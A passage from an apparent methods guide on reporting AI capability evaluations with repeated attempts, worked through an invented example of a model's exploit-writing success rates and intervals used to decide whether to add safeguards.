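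They also recommend documenting and justifying how often the model may resubmit, what feedback it receives, and how evaluators divide the compute between one long attempt and several short ones. Where possible, evaluators should show whether an improvement comes from solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more reliably, or using less compute.

To identify new tasks, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two attempts succeeded, which guards against lucky successes. With five attempts and a grader that accepts 1% of failures, a model with no ability would get credit for 4.9% of tasks if one success were enough, but only 0.1% if two were required. However, requiring two successes can also miss abilities that rarely succeed. A model with a real success rate of 10% would get credit 8% of the time instead of 41%.

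Their recommendations don't cover grader error, intervals or the number of configurations tried. A complete report has to combine their advice on compute with the Network's advice on records and uncertainty, and also describe the attacker's circumstances.

### An example report

Suppose a developer is deciding whether a new model needs extra safeguards against people who use it to write exploits. The developer will add them if an attacker spending $500 per software flaw could exploit at least half of the flaws in a test suite. Each attempt costs $50, so the attacker gets ten attempts per flaw. The numbers in this example are invented.

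| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | An attacker with a private copy of the software, ten attempts per flaw, and a fresh start each time |
| Tasks and attempts | 20 held-out tasks with 20 attempts each, fixed in advance |
| Raw counts | 58 confirmed successes in 400 attempts: none on 8 tasks, 1 on each of 4, 2 on each of 3, 5 on each of 2, 10 on each of 2, and 18 on 1 |
| Token budget | 10 million per attempt. Of the 58 successes, 34 came within 2.5 million tokens and 47 within 5 million |
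| Feedback | The model could run its exploit on a local copy. It had no answer key and one submission per attempt |
| Selector | Running the exploit, which the attacker can also do |
| Accepted attempts | The automated test accepted 64. Reviewers reran them all and rejected 6 |
| Rejected attempts | Reviewers read 100 of the 336 and found no missed success |
| Configurations | 12 tried on 10 other tasks, where the best succeeded in 24% of attempts. Only that one went on to the held-out tasks |
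| Safeguards | Disabled |

The evaluators calculate coverage for each task from the raw counts, then average it across tasks. The intervals below are based on the spread between tasks, so they account for the chance that other flaws could have been easier or harder.

| Figure | Estimate | 95% interval | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt success rate | 14.5% | 4% to 25% | What an attacker with one attempt could expect, and a basis for comparing models at the same budget |
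| Coverage over ten attempts | 46% | 28% to 65% | The attacker in question may or may not reach half the flaws |
| Tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts | 12 of 20 | None, as this is a count | The model can exploit these 12 flaws under the test conditions |

The third figure is above the developer's threshold of one half, but it is for an attacker with twice as many attempts as the $500 would buy. The relevant figure for the decision is coverage over ten attempts. Its estimate is slightly below the threshold, but its interval extends well above the threshold.

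Checking the accepted attempts lowered the single-attempt success rate from 16% to 14.5% and coverage over ten attempts from 56% to 46%. All six false successes were on tasks the model never solved correctly, four of them on a single task with a flawed test.

The reviewers' other check was less conclusive. They found no missed successes, but they read fewer than a third of the rejected attempts, so there could plausibly be as many as eight among the rest. If each of those eight were on a different unsolved task, coverage over ten attempts would be 66%. The evaluators should probably read the remaining 236 attempts to settle this before anyone relies on the 46% figure.

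A larger token budget would probably also raise the figure. Doubling the budget from 5 to 10 million tokens per attempt added 11 successes, and the number was still rising when the attempts ended. An attacker with the same $500 might do better with five attempts of 20 million tokens each, but the evaluators didn't test this.

The report should include the 24% score on the tuning tasks, but not as the main result, because it was the best of twelve results and those ten tasks may have been easier than the held-out ones. Readers can use it to judge how much the choice of configuration might have inflated the score.

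These results don't show that the model is below the threshold. If the estimate stayed at 46%, evaluators would need about 500 similar tasks to bring the top of the interval down to 50%, and few could build that many. Under its own rule, a cautious developer would add the safeguards. The evaluators could report the result in one sentence: "With ten attempts per flaw, at a total cost of $500, the model exploited an estimated 46% of flaws at least once (95% interval 28% to 65%), compared with 14.5% in a single attempt."
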